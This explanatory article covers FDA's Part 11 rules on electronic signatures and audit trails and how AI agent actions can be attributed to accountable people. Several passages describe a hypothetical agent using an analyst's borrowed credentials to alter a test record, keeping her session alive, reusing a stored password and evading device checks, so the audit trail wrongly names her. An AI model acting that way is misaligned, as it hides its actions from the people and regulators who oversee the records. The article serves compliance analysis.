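# Attributing AI agent actions to accountable humans under electronic signature regulation

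## What Part 11 covers and why it asks for a name

Part 11 (Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 11) is the United States regulation that sets the conditions under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts electronic records and electronic signatures in place of paper records and handwritten signatures. FDA issued it in March 1997. It matters most to firms that make medicines or medical devices or run clinical trials. Federal law requires these firms to keep many records, often with the name of whoever did the work, and they now keep many of them on computers.

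Firms do not have to use electronic records. In *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), the notice containing the final rule and its replies to public comments, FDA told firms that doubted their systems to stay with paper. But once a firm keeps a required record in electronic form, Part 11 applies to it from creation through archiving and retrieval. If someone uses a word processor as a typewriter, then prints, signs and files the document on paper, the rule does not apply.

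Part 11 once covered everything FDA regulates. *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), as it now appears in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, contains exemptions that FDA added between 2004 and 2021, all for food rules. Part 11 now applies mainly to drugs, biological products, devices and clinical trials.

### Predicate rules and the quality unit

The duties to keep and sign records come from what FDA calls predicate rules, not from Part 11. In guidance from 2003, FDA used the term for the requirements in the two main statutes behind its work and in all of its regulations other than Part 11. The predicate rule therefore determines whether an entry needs a name, while Part 11 sets out what a computer system must do before that name counts.

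For a drug factory, the main predicate rule is Part 211, the manufacturing rules in the eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978). It requires a record for every batch, listing the ingredient weights, equipment, test results and yield. The record must also identify the people who performed each significant step and those who supervised or checked it. The wording of such requirements varies between records, which caused some trouble later. The master record, from which the firm copies each batch record, needs a full handwritten signature. A laboratory test needs the initials or signature of the tester and of a second person who reviewed the data. For the steps of a batch, Part 211 requires only "identification".

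Part 211 also requires every drug firm to have a quality control unit ("quality unit"), which has authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels, procedures, specifications and finished products. The unit must review and approve all of a batch's production records before the firm releases it, and if something went wrong, it must make sure the problem was fully investigated. The unit in effect has a veto, but it decides largely by reading records, so it has little ability to stop a bad product if the records are false.

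Part 11 adds its own conditions. The firm must validate its system (test it to show that it works as intended), limit access to authorised people, and keep an audit trail, a computer-generated, time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted a record. Each electronic signature must belong to one individual and appear with the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the signature's meaning, such as review or approval. The firm must also have written policies that hold individuals responsible for what they do under their signatures.

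### From a request in 1991 to a rule in 1997

Part 11 grew out of an initiative by drug manufacturers who wanted to use electronic signatures under the manufacturing rules, according to the Coalition for 21 CFR Part 11 (2004), an industry group. FDA's own papers support this account, and no statute required the agency to write the rule. In July 1991 the drug company Burroughs Wellcome told FDA staff about its plans for a highly automated plant with paperless production records. In October it petitioned FDA to accept electronic identification where the rules called for handwriting. That December FDA told the manufacturers' trade association that the manufacturing rules neither anticipated nor permitted this.

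The agency had by then set up a working group, which reported its findings in FDA's *Electronic Identification/Signature Working Group Progress Report* (1992). In October 1991, some weeks before the group was formed, its future chairman, Paul Motise, had searched a database of regulatory documents for "sign", "signature" and their variants. He found the words in 132 sections of the regulations that FDA administers, but found no definition of "signature". The group concluded that guidance could not change what the existing rules meant by a signature, and that FDA would have to amend the rules.

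In July 1992, FDA published an advance notice asking for views and received 53 comments. It published a proposed rule in August 1994 and received 49 more. The final rule appeared on 20 March 1997 and took effect that August. The 1992 notice dealt mainly with signatures, but the proposed rule also covered unsigned electronic records, and some firms complained. FDA replied that a signature is only as trustworthy as the record it is attached to, and that people falsify unsigned records too.

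### Why FDA wanted stricter controls than paper has

Two commenters reasonably objected that FDA should not require controls for electronic systems that paper never needed, unless it could identify a risk specific to electronic systems. FDA answered that electronic records are easier to falsify without detection.

An entry on paper stays where the writer put it. People customarily correct it by striking it through so that the old figure remains legible, and tampering tends to leave physical evidence. With a database, software assembles what appears on the screen from data in several places, and a badly or dishonestly written query can misrepresent that data. Someone can also overwrite a value and destroy the original without a trace. More people can usually reach the system than could reach a filing cabinet. Electronic signatures are vulnerable too, since a person can lend or lose a password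 but cannot readily lend their handwriting.

This compares paper with a database that lacks effective controls, as FDA said. It is consistent with what firms had told the agency a few years earlier, that a secure and validated system identifies people at least as well as ink does. Part 11 is an attempt to get from the first kind of system to the second. FDA accepted that most employees are honest, but in its experience some people falsify records when doing so is easy and discovery is unlikely, and it wrote the controls for those cases.

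### Why a person's name and not the firm's

FDA explained why the record has to lead to an individual in *Electronic Signatures; Electronic Records* (1994), the proposed rule. It wrote that its enforcement puts equal emphasis on individuals and corporations, and that it often has to establish the responsibility of both, which makes it vital that key individuals sign the documents it may use as evidence. The agency was rejecting one commenter's argument that the record need not lead to an individual because FDA's business is with the conduct of companies, and what a particular employee did is the company's concern.

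FDA's lawyers had anticipated a similar argument in the 1992 report. The main criminal statute on false statements to the government carries up to five years in prison and covers false entries in a firm's own files that the government may inspect. Most courts required the falsehood to be material, meaning capable of influencing the agency. A defendant charged over a false signature in a batch record might therefore argue that the agency has no reason to care who signed, as long as it was someone from the firm. The lawyers were not persuaded, because so much of FDA's work depends on credible records, but they thought the problem could arise.

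There was also a psychological reason. Many firms wanted the rule to say electronic "identification", but FDA kept the word "signature" because people attach legal and personal significance to signing, and it hoped they would take electronic signing as seriously. In 1978 it had rejected employee numbers as a substitute for initials, partly for the same reason. This kind of deterrence works on people because they can feel ashamed or fear prosecution.

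Many commenters pointed out that a signature shows who signed but not whether that person had the authority to. FDA partly agreed, but said that a signature with a job title is by custom a reasonable sign of authority, and that a computer can check the signer against a list. So a record may have to show separately who acted, who authorised the action, and who is accountable if it was wrong. On paper, the signature of an employee with the right job title usually showed all three well enough, so there was little reason to separate them.

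### How FDA enforces the rules

Enforcement begins with an inspection, in which investigators visit a site, read records and watch employees at work. Under Part 11 they may also examine the hardware and software, because the records alone would not show whether the controls work. FDA reserved the right to obtain passwords and private cryptographic keys when it suspects fraud, and compared this to taking handwriting samples.

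If the investigators find conditions that they believe may break the law, they list them on a Form 483 and give it to the firm's management at the end of the visit. The list is not a final decision by the agency, and a firm can dispute it or promise corrections. A clean inspection does not amount to approval either. One commenter on the proposed rule argued that FDA must have accepted the older electronic systems, since its investigators had never objected to them on a Form 483, but the agency rejected that inference.

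When the violations are significant, or the firm's reply is poor, FDA can send a public warning letter telling the firm that it has significantly broken the law and must correct the problem. The firm normally has 15 working days to reply. FDA can also place a foreign plant on import alert, which lets it detain the plant's products at the border without examining them first. An import alert can shut a manufacturer out of the American market for years, and a firm may well fear it more than a warning letter. The government can also go to court to seize products, obtain an injunction against the firm and its managers, or prosecute either.

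The charge in these cases usually rests on the predicate rule. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug is "adulterated" if the firm did not follow good manufacturing practice in making it, regardless of what the drug contains. FDA's biologics centre wrote in the 1992 report that it would treat inaccurate entries in required records, on paper or on a computer, as violations of that provision. A batch with no chemical defect can therefore be unlawful to sell because its records are inaccurate. The predicate rules still applied in this way after FDA narrowed its enforcement of Part 11 in 2003.

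### One batch of tablets, four ways to use an agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose steps towards a goal and carries them out in other systems. Ordinary factory software runs a sequence that the firm has fixed and tested beforehand. An agent asked to find out why a batch failed chooses which records to open, which data to compare and what to write, and these steps may differ from one batch to the next.

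When a firm makes a batch of tablets, an operator weighs out the active ingredient. A second person examines the container to confirm that the quality unit had released the material, that the weight matches the batch record and that the label is right. If a sample taken while the press is running fails an in-process test because several tablets are too light, the firm must investigate, consider whether the problem affects other batches, and write down its conclusions, typically in what the industry calls a deviation report. Finally, the quality unit reviews the whole file and decides whether to release or reject the batch.

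Machines have long had a place in this sequence. FDA's *Computerized Drug Processing; Identification of "Persons" on Batch Production and Control Records* (1987), a policy first issued in 1982, dealt with batch steps where the "person" performing or checking the work was a computer. FDA would accept this if the firm documented and validated the program and recorded checks at the first step, the last step and any branching in between. When automated equipment does the weighing, Part 211 now requires only one person instead of two. That person verifies the work, and the batch record must identify them. These provisions suit a machine that does the same thing every time.

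An agent could enter the tablet batch under four arrangements.

1. The agent drafts and a person signs. It reads the weighing data, the press settings and some earlier reports, and writes the deviation report. An investigator at the firm reads the draft and signs it. The record names the investigator, and the signature alone does not show how closely he or she read the draft.

2. The agent works through its own agent account, a login that the firm issued to the agent and that no person uses. It opens the deviation report, attaches the test results and puts the batch on hold, and the log attributes each entry to that account. Who acted is clear. Who set the agent to work, and who answers for a wrong entry, the firm has to record somewhere else.

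3. The agent works on borrowed credentials. A laboratory analyst logs in and leaves it to work in her session, where it changes a sample number in the test record. The log shows her name against a change she did not make and may not know about.

4. The agent approves under a standing authorisation. The head of the quality unit gives permission in advance for it to release any batch whose records meet a list of criteria. It closes the deviation report and releases the tablets, supposing that FDA would accept such a release at all. A person authorised this class of decision, and no person considered this batch.

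The arrangements can overlap. A standing authorisation gives an agent permission to act, but the agent still has to log in through its own account or someone else's. A single batch record could easily contain a person's weighing check, a deviation report that an agent drafted, a test result that it altered in the analyst's session and a release that it issued overnight, with a human name against each.

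## How a signature is tied to one person

Suppose the head of the quality unit reads the file on the tablet batch, decides that the underweight tablets were an isolated fault, and releases the batch with an electronic signature. Months later, after complaints come in, FDA inspects the plant, and she says she did not sign the release. Part 11's signature controls are meant to let the firm and FDA answer that denial.

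Under the rule, as FDA words it, firms must ensure that a signer "cannot readily repudiate the signed record as not genuine". To repudiate a signature is to disown it. In its 1997 replies to comments, FDA listed three things that a signer should not readily be able to say:

- that she did not sign the record;
- that the record carrying her signature is not the one she signed;
- that someone altered the record after she signed it.

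One commenter wanted the clause deleted, arguing that people can repudiate anything at any time once lawyers are involved. FDA kept it because it expected more people to try if there were no controls. It also said that the word "readily" shows the rule doesn't require an absolute guarantee. The head of quality can still deny the release, and the controls only provide evidence against her. Another commenter wanted the clause to cover sending and receiving records too. FDA agreed that this was important but limited the clause to whether the signed record is genuine, so it doesn't cover whether the warehouse received her release.

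### Checking who the signer is

Under section 11.100, a firm may never reassign one person's signature to another. The firm must verify a person's identity before issuing them a signature or any element of one. FDA added "any element" because a firm often assigns only the user code and lets the employee choose the password.

FDA warned that without this check, an impostor could go on signing for a long time despite the other controls. Those controls mostly test whether the signer is using the right credential, which an impostor with a properly issued account would have. The check therefore makes it hard for the head of quality to deny a signature by claiming that a stranger opened an account in her name.

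Some multinational firms thought the requirement to verify identity was impractical for a scattered workforce. FDA replied that impersonation is easier when workers are scattered, that firms presumably check identity when they hire people, and that a local office can do the verification. The rule does not prescribe a method. For clinical trials, FDA's *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024) suggests official identity documents, security questions, or strong login credentials combined with a second authentication factor or video observation. Security questions seem the weakest of these because they work only if the firm already has the right person's answers.

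Only the combination of user code and password has to be unique. Two employees may choose the same password, and a firm may give a former employee's user code to a new employee with a different password, though FDA advised against reusing codes. FDA expects firms to retire the signatures of people who leave. A group may share a login for reading records, but nobody may sign with it. Inspectors later found shared passwords, among other faults.

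### The letter to FDA

A firm that uses electronic signatures must also certify to FDA in writing that it intends them to be the legally binding equivalent of handwritten ones. The 1994 proposal would have made the firm certify that its system guaranteed the authenticity, validity and binding nature of every signature. Many commenters objected that no one could give such a guarantee, and some suspected that FDA only wanted to make its own litigation easier. FDA then reduced the certification to the current statement of intent.

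A single letter of non-repudiation can cover all of a firm's present and future employees. Someone must sign it by hand, but the eCFR's *General requirements* (1997), as amended in March 2023, lets the firm send it electronically. FDA's *Letters of Non-Repudiation Agreement* offers two models. In one, the firm lists particular employees and each of them signs. The other covers every signature by the company's "employees, agents, or representatives". That phrase dates from the 1997 notice, in which FDA also said that electronic signatures are those of individual human beings.

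The letter is meant to counter the excuse that clicking a button was never supposed to count as signing. FDA feared this argument would lead to confusion and possibly extensive litigation, and it hoped a letter on file would also impress on employees the seriousness of signing. Despite its name, the letter can't be used to rebut any of the three denials. It isn't evidence of who released the tablets or what the record contained at the time.

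### Two components, and the lighter rule within a session

Section 11.200 requires a signature to have at least two distinct components, such as a user code and a password, unless it relies on biometrics. Several commenters wanted to use a password alone, arguing that a code adds little security and that nobody would want to break into a manufacturing system. Commenters had also defended passwords such as the names of children and pets. FDA thought that with a password alone, one employee could too easily discover another's password by chance or deduction and sign as that person. It accepted that a user code has no security value by itself, but requiring one means that a guessed password has to match a particular account.

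FDA first proposed that people enter both components at every signing, but relaxed this requirement after commenters pointed out that it would be tedious for someone signing many records in a row. If the head of quality releases six batches in one continuous session, she enters both components for the first and at least one for each of the other five. That one must be something only she can use, which in practice means the password. FDA regarded logging on as effectively the first signing. Once the session ends, she needs both components again.

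If the signer walks away, someone else could sign in her session. To prevent this, FDA called for stringent controls: the signer stays close to the workstation, the system logs her out after a short idle period, and only she knows the password she must still enter for each signing. These controls make it hard for her to deny signing the fourth release of the afternoon, because whoever signed it knew her password and was using her session within minutes of her last action.

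These precautions are meant to stop a second person from using the keyboard. They would do much less against an AI agent that uses borrowed credentials and works in her session while she is sitting there. The agent's activity could keep the idle timer from running out, and if the browser has stored her password, the agent may be able to enter that too.

### Use by the owner alone

Only the genuine owner may use a signature. The firm must also run the system so that nobody else can use it unless at least two people collaborate. FDA was thinking of a card or token left on a desk. If the card alone were enough to sign, whoever found it could release a batch unaided. If signing also requires a password, the finder has to get it from the owner, and FDA reasoned that people are less willing to cheat when an accomplice might expose them.

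The requirement also makes it harder for the head of quality to deny that she signed. She will usually have to admit that she told someone her password, which is itself a breach, or explain how someone got it some other way.

Commenters objected that a determined person can break a security measure without help. They were right, since someone who watches the head of quality type her password needs no accomplice. System administrators are a harder case. FDA saw no need for them to know users' passwords, because their privileges let them help people who forget one. But an administrator could presumably set a new password for the head of quality and sign as her without help. The firm would then depend on a log of the reset, or on her noticing that her old password no longer works.

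FDA refused to replace "attempted use" with "unauthorized use", because the new wording might imply that people may use someone else's signature with permission. It also rejected letting supervisors override a subordinate's signature. If the head of quality disagrees with the reviewer who signed the batch record, she can overrule the reviewer and sign separately, but the first signature has to stay, and FDA would treat replacing it as falsification.

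Biometric signatures, which use a feature such as a fingerprint or voice, need no second component, but the firm must design them so that only the owner can use them. They offer stronger evidence when someone denies signing, because a fingerprint is harder than a card to leave where someone else could use it. They can still be misused. One commenter noted that a person might unlock a file for a colleague who claims an emergency, and FDA conceded the point.

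### Looking after codes, passwords and cards

Section 11.300 sets rules for maintaining codes and passwords, all of which bear on a person's claim that they did not sign. The firm must keep each combination of code and password unique and periodically check, recall or change it. It must also cancel lost or stolen cards, guard against misuse, and test cards and tokens when it issues them and periodically afterwards. Some commenters thought changing passwords every two years was enough, but FDA worried about how long an impersonation could then continue.

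FDA wanted security staff to respond to an attempted misuse as they would to a fire alarm. A single typing error need not count as an attempt, but several in quick succession might, as might one on the account of someone who is away or dead. Many commenters saw no point in testing cards, since a broken card only keeps its owner out. FDA answered that a tampered card may still let its holder in, under another person's identity or with extra privileges.

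This evidence can also help an honest signer. If the log shows forty failed attempts on the head of quality's account the night before the release, her denial becomes more believable. Commenters asked for an explicit exception for employees whose signatures someone else had misused. FDA said there would be reasonable limits on disciplining people who were not at fault, but it did not add the exception to the rule because it did not want to encourage people to invent "mistakes".

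### The displayed name and the link to the record

Under section 11.50, any display or printout of the signed release must show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature. A user code can't replace the name, because FDA wanted anyone to be able to see who had signed. FDA also told blood banks that a technician's code alone was not enough for the release of blood.

Several commenters called recording the time of signing unnecessary or costly. FDA replied that the time can be critical in showing whether someone falsified a record. If the head of quality's signature on a release is timed at 2:14 a.m., an investigator can check where that person was, which helps test the claim "I did not sign". The time can also show whether a change came before or after the signature, which helps test the claim "someone altered it". In 1997 FDA asked for the signer's local time. For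 trials that span time zones, it now recommends stating the zone or using Greenwich Mean Time, which makes it easier to put events in order.

Stating the meaning of a signature keeps the signer from later claiming "I signed only to show that I had seen it", an excuse that isn't on FDA's list. It may be the most likely excuse, because several people sign a batch file for different reasons. One commenter complained that none of this information would prevent inaccurate entries. FDA replied that the information was meant instead to document who signed, when, and in what capacity.

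Section 11.70 requires each signature to be linked to its record, so that nobody can cut out, copy or transfer the signature to falsify a record "by ordinary means". Without that link, someone could move the head of quality's signature from the record of a good batch to that of a bad one, or she could sign the bad batch's record and later claim that someone had moved her signature there.

Many commenters preferred to rely on procedures. FDA insisted on a technical link between signature and record because people can get around procedures more easily, and because a record may pass to a recipient whose procedures differ. But it dropped its original phrase, "verifiably bound", and let firms choose the method. A secure reference in a database is enough, as is a software lock that stops people from copying the code that represents a signature.

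A database reference does little to counter a signer's claim that someone altered the record after it was signed. The reference may tie the signature to record number 4471, for example, while someone changes what is stored under that number. In such a system, the audit trail is the main way to show the change.

### Passwords and digital signatures compared

When the head of quality enters her code and password, the system compares them with what it has stored. If they match, it adds a database entry showing that she approved the record and when. That entry is the signature, and how much anyone should trust it depends on the system and the people who run it.

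Part 11 defines a digital signature as an electronic signature that uses cryptography to let others verify the signer's identity and the integrity of the data. The signer has two mathematically related numbers, a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Signing software computes a hash of the record, a number of fixed length that changes unpredictably if anyone alters even one character. A good hash function also makes it impractical to find a second record with the same hash. The software then combines the hash with her private key to produce the signature. To verify the signature, another person recomputes the record's hash and uses the public key to check the signature against it.

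RSA, one of the two standards that FDA named in 1997, does this with remainders. If *h* is the hash, *d* the private key, and *n* and *e* the public key, the signature *s* is

*s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*,

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The verifier computes *s*^*e* mod *n*, which should give back *h*.

Suppose *n* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7 and the hash of the release record is 4. The signature is the remainder when 4^7 = 16,384 is divided by 33, which is 16. The verifier calculates 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33 and so matches the hash. If someone has since changed a tablet weight and the record now hashes to 9, the signature still yields 4 and the check fails. Real keys use an *n* several hundred digits long, because anyone who can split *n* into its prime factors (here 3 and 11) can work out the private key. Real systems also format the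 hash before signing it.

A verifier can therefore use a digital signature to test a signer's claim that this isn't the record she signed, or that someone altered it afterwards, without trusting the firm's database. As FDA noted, a signature copied to another record fails the check. But the check doesn't show who changed a record or what it contained before. The signer's name has to come from outside the mathematics, usually from a certificate in which an authority states that the public key belongs to her, so tying the signature to her still depends on the identity check in section 11.100. The signing time normally comes from a computer's clock, unless an independent service timestamps the signature.

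Part 11 doesn't require digital signatures. It mentions them as an additional measure for "open" systems, where the people responsible for the records don't control who has access. A digital signature is useful as a check only if someone verifies it. According to FDA's *Important Information About Digital/Electronic Signatures*, the agency will not check the signature on a submission unless it orders an inspection involving that submission. FDA also accepts PDF files in which a question mark shows that the software has not validated the signature. This policy covers only documents sent to FDA, and inspectors can still examine the signatures on a plant's own records.

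### What a valid signature proves

If the head of quality denies signing a record, a digital signature is not obviously better evidence than a password signature. The digital signature shows that someone or something used her private key, and the password signature shows that someone or something entered her code and password. If she keeps the key on a card and has unlocked it with a PIN, other software on her computer may be able to submit a record for signing. An AI agent with her password, or with access to the unlocked key, can produce a signature that passes every technical check. The firm has to rely on its identity check, on her keeping the credential to herself, and on whatever else it knows about the day of signing to attribute the signature to her.

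Neither kind of signature proves that the signer read or understood the record, and this includes an investigator signing a deviation report drafted by an agent. Part 11 comes closest by requiring the signed record to show what the signature means, but the word "review" beside a name records only what the signer claimed to have done.

Other federal rules go a little further. Anyone who signs a filing with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission certifies that they have read it, know its contents and believe them to be true, according to the eCFR's *Subscription and verification (Rule 2005)*. This doesn't prove that they read it either, but a signer who didn't has made a false statement. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires electronic reporting systems to keep enough evidence to prove in court that each signer had the opportunity, when signing, to review what they were certifying,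 including any warning that false certification is a crime. The EPA asks for proof of the opportunity presumably because a system can record that it displayed a text but not that anyone read it.

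## How an audit trail records who did what

By the time the head of quality signs the release of the tablet batch, operators and analysts have made many entries in its file and corrected some, mostly without signing. One commenter on the proposed rule did not want Part 11 to require an electronic signature for every entry and correction. FDA replied that the rule didn't require this, because an audit trail can show who did what and when without signatures. The system normally takes the person's name from the login, so the name in the trail is only as reliable as the login.

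Section 11.10(e) (*Controls for closed systems*, eCFR) requires firms to keep a secure, computer-generated log of when "operator entries and actions" created, changed or deleted a record. Read literally, this requires the time of each action but not the name of the person who took it. However, FDA wrote in its 1997 notice that it wanted a record of "essentially who did what, wrote what, and when". In its 2024 guidance on clinical trials, FDA said that each entry must identify the individual and give the date and time, the old value and the new value.

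### What triggers an entry

The audit trail must record information when someone saves it and an action when someone performs it. In FDA's example, an operator types an ingredient's lot number and presses the return key. The trail need not show typing errors she deleted before pressing return, but it must show any correction she saves afterwards. Commands such as opening a valve, starting a manufacturing sequence or turning off an alarm also need an entry, but switching between screens doesn't. The trail should generally cover what people would have had to write down on paper. FDA refused to limit it to "critical" operations because too much of the history would then be missing.

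This leaves a gap, because whoever decides when to save also decides what the trail will miss. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), its guidance on drug manufacturing records, narrows that gap. One of its examples is chromatography, which separates a sample into its ingredients and shows each as a peak. An analyst can make a peak larger or smaller by changing the software settings. FDA expects the laboratory to save the data after every injection of a sample and not just at the end of a set, to log aborted injections, and to keep the result each time someone reprocesses the data. Otherwise an analyst could try several settings and save only the result that passes. An AI agent could do the same in seconds, and by the same reasoning the laboratory would have to keep every result the agent calculated.

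### Who controls the trail, and for how long

Part 11 requires the trail to record events "independently", a word that confused some commenters. FDA explained that the computer system must create the trail, and that letting operators write or change it would defeat its purpose. The trail can be part of the record or a separate file. One commenter wanted trails only for actions that somebody witnesses, but FDA pointed out that people can falsify records with or without a witness. FDA knew of outside companies that supplied time stamps as a kind of electronic notary, but it let firms keep their own trails.

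A system administrator inside the firm may still be able to tamper with an audit trail. In its 2018 guidance, FDA says the firm should assign the administrator role, including any rights to alter files and settings, to someone who isn't responsible for the content of the records. An agent that writes test records and also has administrator rights would break this separation.

Each entry, like a signature, needs a time as well as a date so that a reader can tell the order of events, such as when operators added each ingredient. FDA let firms choose the unit of time, provided it is meaningful for documenting human actions. A timestamp to the nearest minute may be adequate for a person, but it would not show the order of twenty changes an agent made within that minute.

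A change to a record must not obscure what was there before. Several commenters wanted this rule to apply only to entries meant as updates, but FDA answered that someone could disguise a falsification as an update. The firm must keep the audit trail for at least as long as its record, a period that the predicate rule usually sets. FDA may inspect and copy the trail, and it insisted on electronic copies of records partly because a printout may leave the trail out.

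### A trail for the failed test

Suppose that an operator takes a numbered sample from the tablet press every 15 minutes, starting with sample 1 at 8:00, and that an analyst called Novak weighs 20 tablets from each. The trail for the test that failed might look like this (the entries are invented, and all from one day):

| Time | User | Field | Old value | New value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
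| 10:42:10 | R. Novak, analyst | Sample number | none | 17 | none |
| 10:51:37 | R. Novak, analyst | Tablets under the weight limit | none | 4 of 20 | none |
| 11:20:31 | R. Novak, analyst | Sample number | 17 | 11 | Misread label |

A reviewer would skim the first two lines, which only show Novak filling in the form, and stop at the third, which shows that she changed the sample number half an hour after learning that the test had failed. The firm uses that number to work out which tablets are suspect. If it was sample 11, they came off the press around 10:30, and if it was sample 17, around noon.

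The reviewer can check the change against the press records. The operator didn't take sample 17 until 12:00, so nobody could have weighed it at 10:42, and the original entry was wrong. Sample 11 is plausible because it was the latest one available at the time, and the label on the sample would show whether it was the one weighed. If Novak had instead changed "4 of 20" to "0 of 20" and given "typing error" as the reason, the reviewer would want to see the weights that the balance recorded.

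Part 11 doesn't require the last column, the reason for the change. One commenter asked for it, but FDA said that other rules already require a reason where one is needed. One of these, the rule for laboratory safety studies (reproduced in CustomsMobile, 1978), requires a reason for every change and the identity of the responsible individual, even where an automated system collects the data. FDA has enforced this rule. Ofni Systems' *Warning Letter* quotes the agency's objection to a trail in which observations of "normal" had disappeared without an explanation.

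According to R&D World's *Key aspects that ensure data integrity in computerized systems*, the American drug manufacturing rules contain no general requirement to record the reason for a change, although their European counterpart, Annex 11, does. In its 2018 guidance, however, FDA says that laboratories should document their justification for reprocessing chromatography data. A draft revision of Annex 11, reprinted in Part 11 Solutions' *EU Draft Annex 11*, would go further by having the system prompt the user for a reason at each change.

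### Reviewing the trail

FDA compares reviewing an audit trail to looking at the cross-outs on a paper record. Whoever reviews a record under the manufacturing rules should also review its audit trail, and just as often. For a batch record, this means after each significant step and again before release. The quality unit must review the trails as part of the production and control records. Where the rules don't set a frequency, the firm sets one based on risk, including how critical the data are and what other controls exist. FDA says a firm might review instrument communication logs on that basis.

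A failed result must remain visible to the quality unit. Even if the firm shows that Novak's test was invalid, for example because the balance was faulty, the batch record must include the original result and the investigation that justified setting it aside.

A commentary on LexBlog pointed out that FDA didn't make clear how much of the trail the quality unit must read before it releases a batch. The European revision acknowledges that reading every entry may not be effective. The text reprinted by Part 11 Solutions says that reviewers should look for changes to critical data that suggest a violation and verify the reasons for them, and that they shouldn't have been directly involved in the work. Inspectors have found plants where the trail was switched off and nobody read it.

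### Human actions and device operations

The 1994 proposal would have required the audit trail to document every "write-to-file operation", meaning every time the system stored anything. Many commenters objected that this would include swap files and the temporary copies that a word processor makes. Some wanted trails only for information that people record, while others wanted them to cover information from devices too. One commenter thought trails were unnecessary for systems that acquire data automatically, while another thought they were critical for those systems.

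FDA said it had never meant to include such background recordings, and it dropped the phrase. Its primary concern "at this time" was the integrity of human actions. It would propose an amendment if experience showed that it also needed to require audit trails of device operations and entries.

Section 11.10(e) of FDA's Part 11, which requires audit trails, still refers to "operator entries and actions". In the version in force in August 2026, the only sections amended since 1997 are the one on scope and the one with the general requirements for electronic signatures.

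In 2024 FDA advised that each item of data in a clinical trial should have an authorised "data originator", which may be a person, a computer system or a device. For example, if a glucose sensor transmits readings without human intervention, the audit trail should name the sensor. The sponsor, usually the company running the trial, should keep a list of authorised originators for inspectors. So FDA will accept an audit trail that names a machine, at least for trial data. But this advice isn't binding, and the example covers a sensor reporting its own measurements, not a system correcting an analyst's entry.

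An AI agent's change to a record needs an audit trail entry. Part 11 defines neither "operator" nor "device operation", so a firm could argue that 11.10(e) doesn't cover what an agent does because the agent is software, but that argument is weak. FDA was excluding things like swap files, whereas an agent that changes a sample number is doing an analyst's work, and on paper somebody would have had to write that change down. The next sentence of 11.10(e), which bans obscuring earlier information, isn't limited to operators. In its 2018 guidance, FDA also expects firms to make it impossible to modify required manufacturing data without a record of the modification, whoever or whatever makes it. It is harder to decide whose name should be on the entry for an agent's change.

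### Checks that can stop a change

An audit trail only shows a change after someone has made it. Other parts of section 11.10 are meant to prevent improper changes, and FDA has been firmer about enforcing them. In its 2003 guidance, *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, FDA said it did not intend to enforce Part 11's audit trail requirement while it re-examined the rule, but would continue to enforce the predicate rules, the limits on access, and the checks on authority, devices and sequence. A firm with no audit trail for the tablet batch therefore faces a greater risk of enforcement under Part 211, which is a predicate rule, than under 11.10(e).

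Section 11.10(d) limits system access to authorised individuals. One commenter thought controlling access to documents was enough, but FDA replied that an intruder who never opens a record can still do harm, for instance by changing the password requirements so that others can get in and alter records.

Authority checks, under 11.10(g), limit what each user can do after logging in. Novak, for example, can enter test results but can't release a batch. A firm might code each type of record by the job titles or departments that may sign it, or list the records each employee may sign. The check doesn't have to be automatic. Part 211 similarly allows only "authorized personnel" to change production records. The words "individuals" in 11.10(g) and "personnel" in Part 211 fit an agent awkwardly, but the software that enforces these limits checks only accounts, and it will treat an agent account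 like any other.

Device checks, under 11.10(h), apply where the firm has decided that only certain equipment may send data or commands. If only one workstation may issue a critical command, for example, the system checks the identity of the sending device. FDA first proposed checking the device's location but dropped the word "location" after commenters raised the problem of mobile devices. A device check might detect an agent that uses Novak's login from a server elsewhere, but it won't detect one that runs in the browser on her own workstation.

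Under 11.10(f), the system enforces the order of steps where appropriate, so that, for example, nobody can release a batch while its deviation report is still open. FDA declined to limit this to critical steps, because the timing of a step can matter even if the step isn't critical. This is probably the most useful of the checks against an agent, which chooses its own steps, because it works the same way whoever is acting. But it only tests whether a step has happened, so an agent that can close the deviation report can close it badly and then release the batch.

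### The same trail with an agent

Now suppose that an agent is involved in the 11:20 correction, or later in the release of the batch. The log would show the following under the four arrangements:

| Arrangement | User in the log | Change | Reason in the log | Who made the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | R. Novak, analyst | Sample number 17 to 11 | Misread label | Novak |
| 1. Agent drafts, person signs | R. Novak, analyst | Sample number 17 to 11 | Misread label | Novak, at the agent's suggestion |
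| 2. Agent account | lab-agent-02 | Sample number 17 to 11 | Sample 17 not taken until 12:00 | The agent |
| 3. Borrowed credentials | R. Novak, analyst | Sample number 17 to 11 | Misread label | The agent |
| 4. Standing authorisation | release-agent-01, or the head of quality | Batch status from "on hold" to "released" | Release criteria met | The agent |

When the agent only drafts, it notices that sample 17 didn't exist at 10:42 and proposes a correction. Novak looks at the label, agrees, and saves and signs the change. The log is accurate, because she did make the change, but readers wouldn't know from it that the agent had suggested the correction. The trail can leave out the agent's draft, just as it can leave out typing errors fixed before the return key is pressed. In one comparable case, where a clinical trial system queries an entry and prompts the user to correct it, FDA says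 that the trail should include the original entry, the fact that the system prompted a correction, and the change. A drug firm could record an agent's suggestions in the same way.

With an agent account, a reviewer can tell that software made the change and can check the stated reason against the press records. But the entry doesn't identify a person. In 2018 FDA wrote that firms must be able to attribute changes to production records and laboratory data to "a specific individual", and lab-agent-02 is not an individual. Besides a separate record of who started the agent, the firm might need a more detailed log to show what the agent was told to do.

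When an agent uses Novak's credentials, the audit trail records the same entry as if Novak had made the change personally. The entry is complete, with a user, a time, the old and new values, and a reason. Novak's account was authorised to make the change, and no operator tampered with the log. In *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, Buta complained that many quality and IT teams think they have met the requirement once they log who changed what, with a timestamp. This log would satisfy those teams, even though it names Novak instead of the agent.

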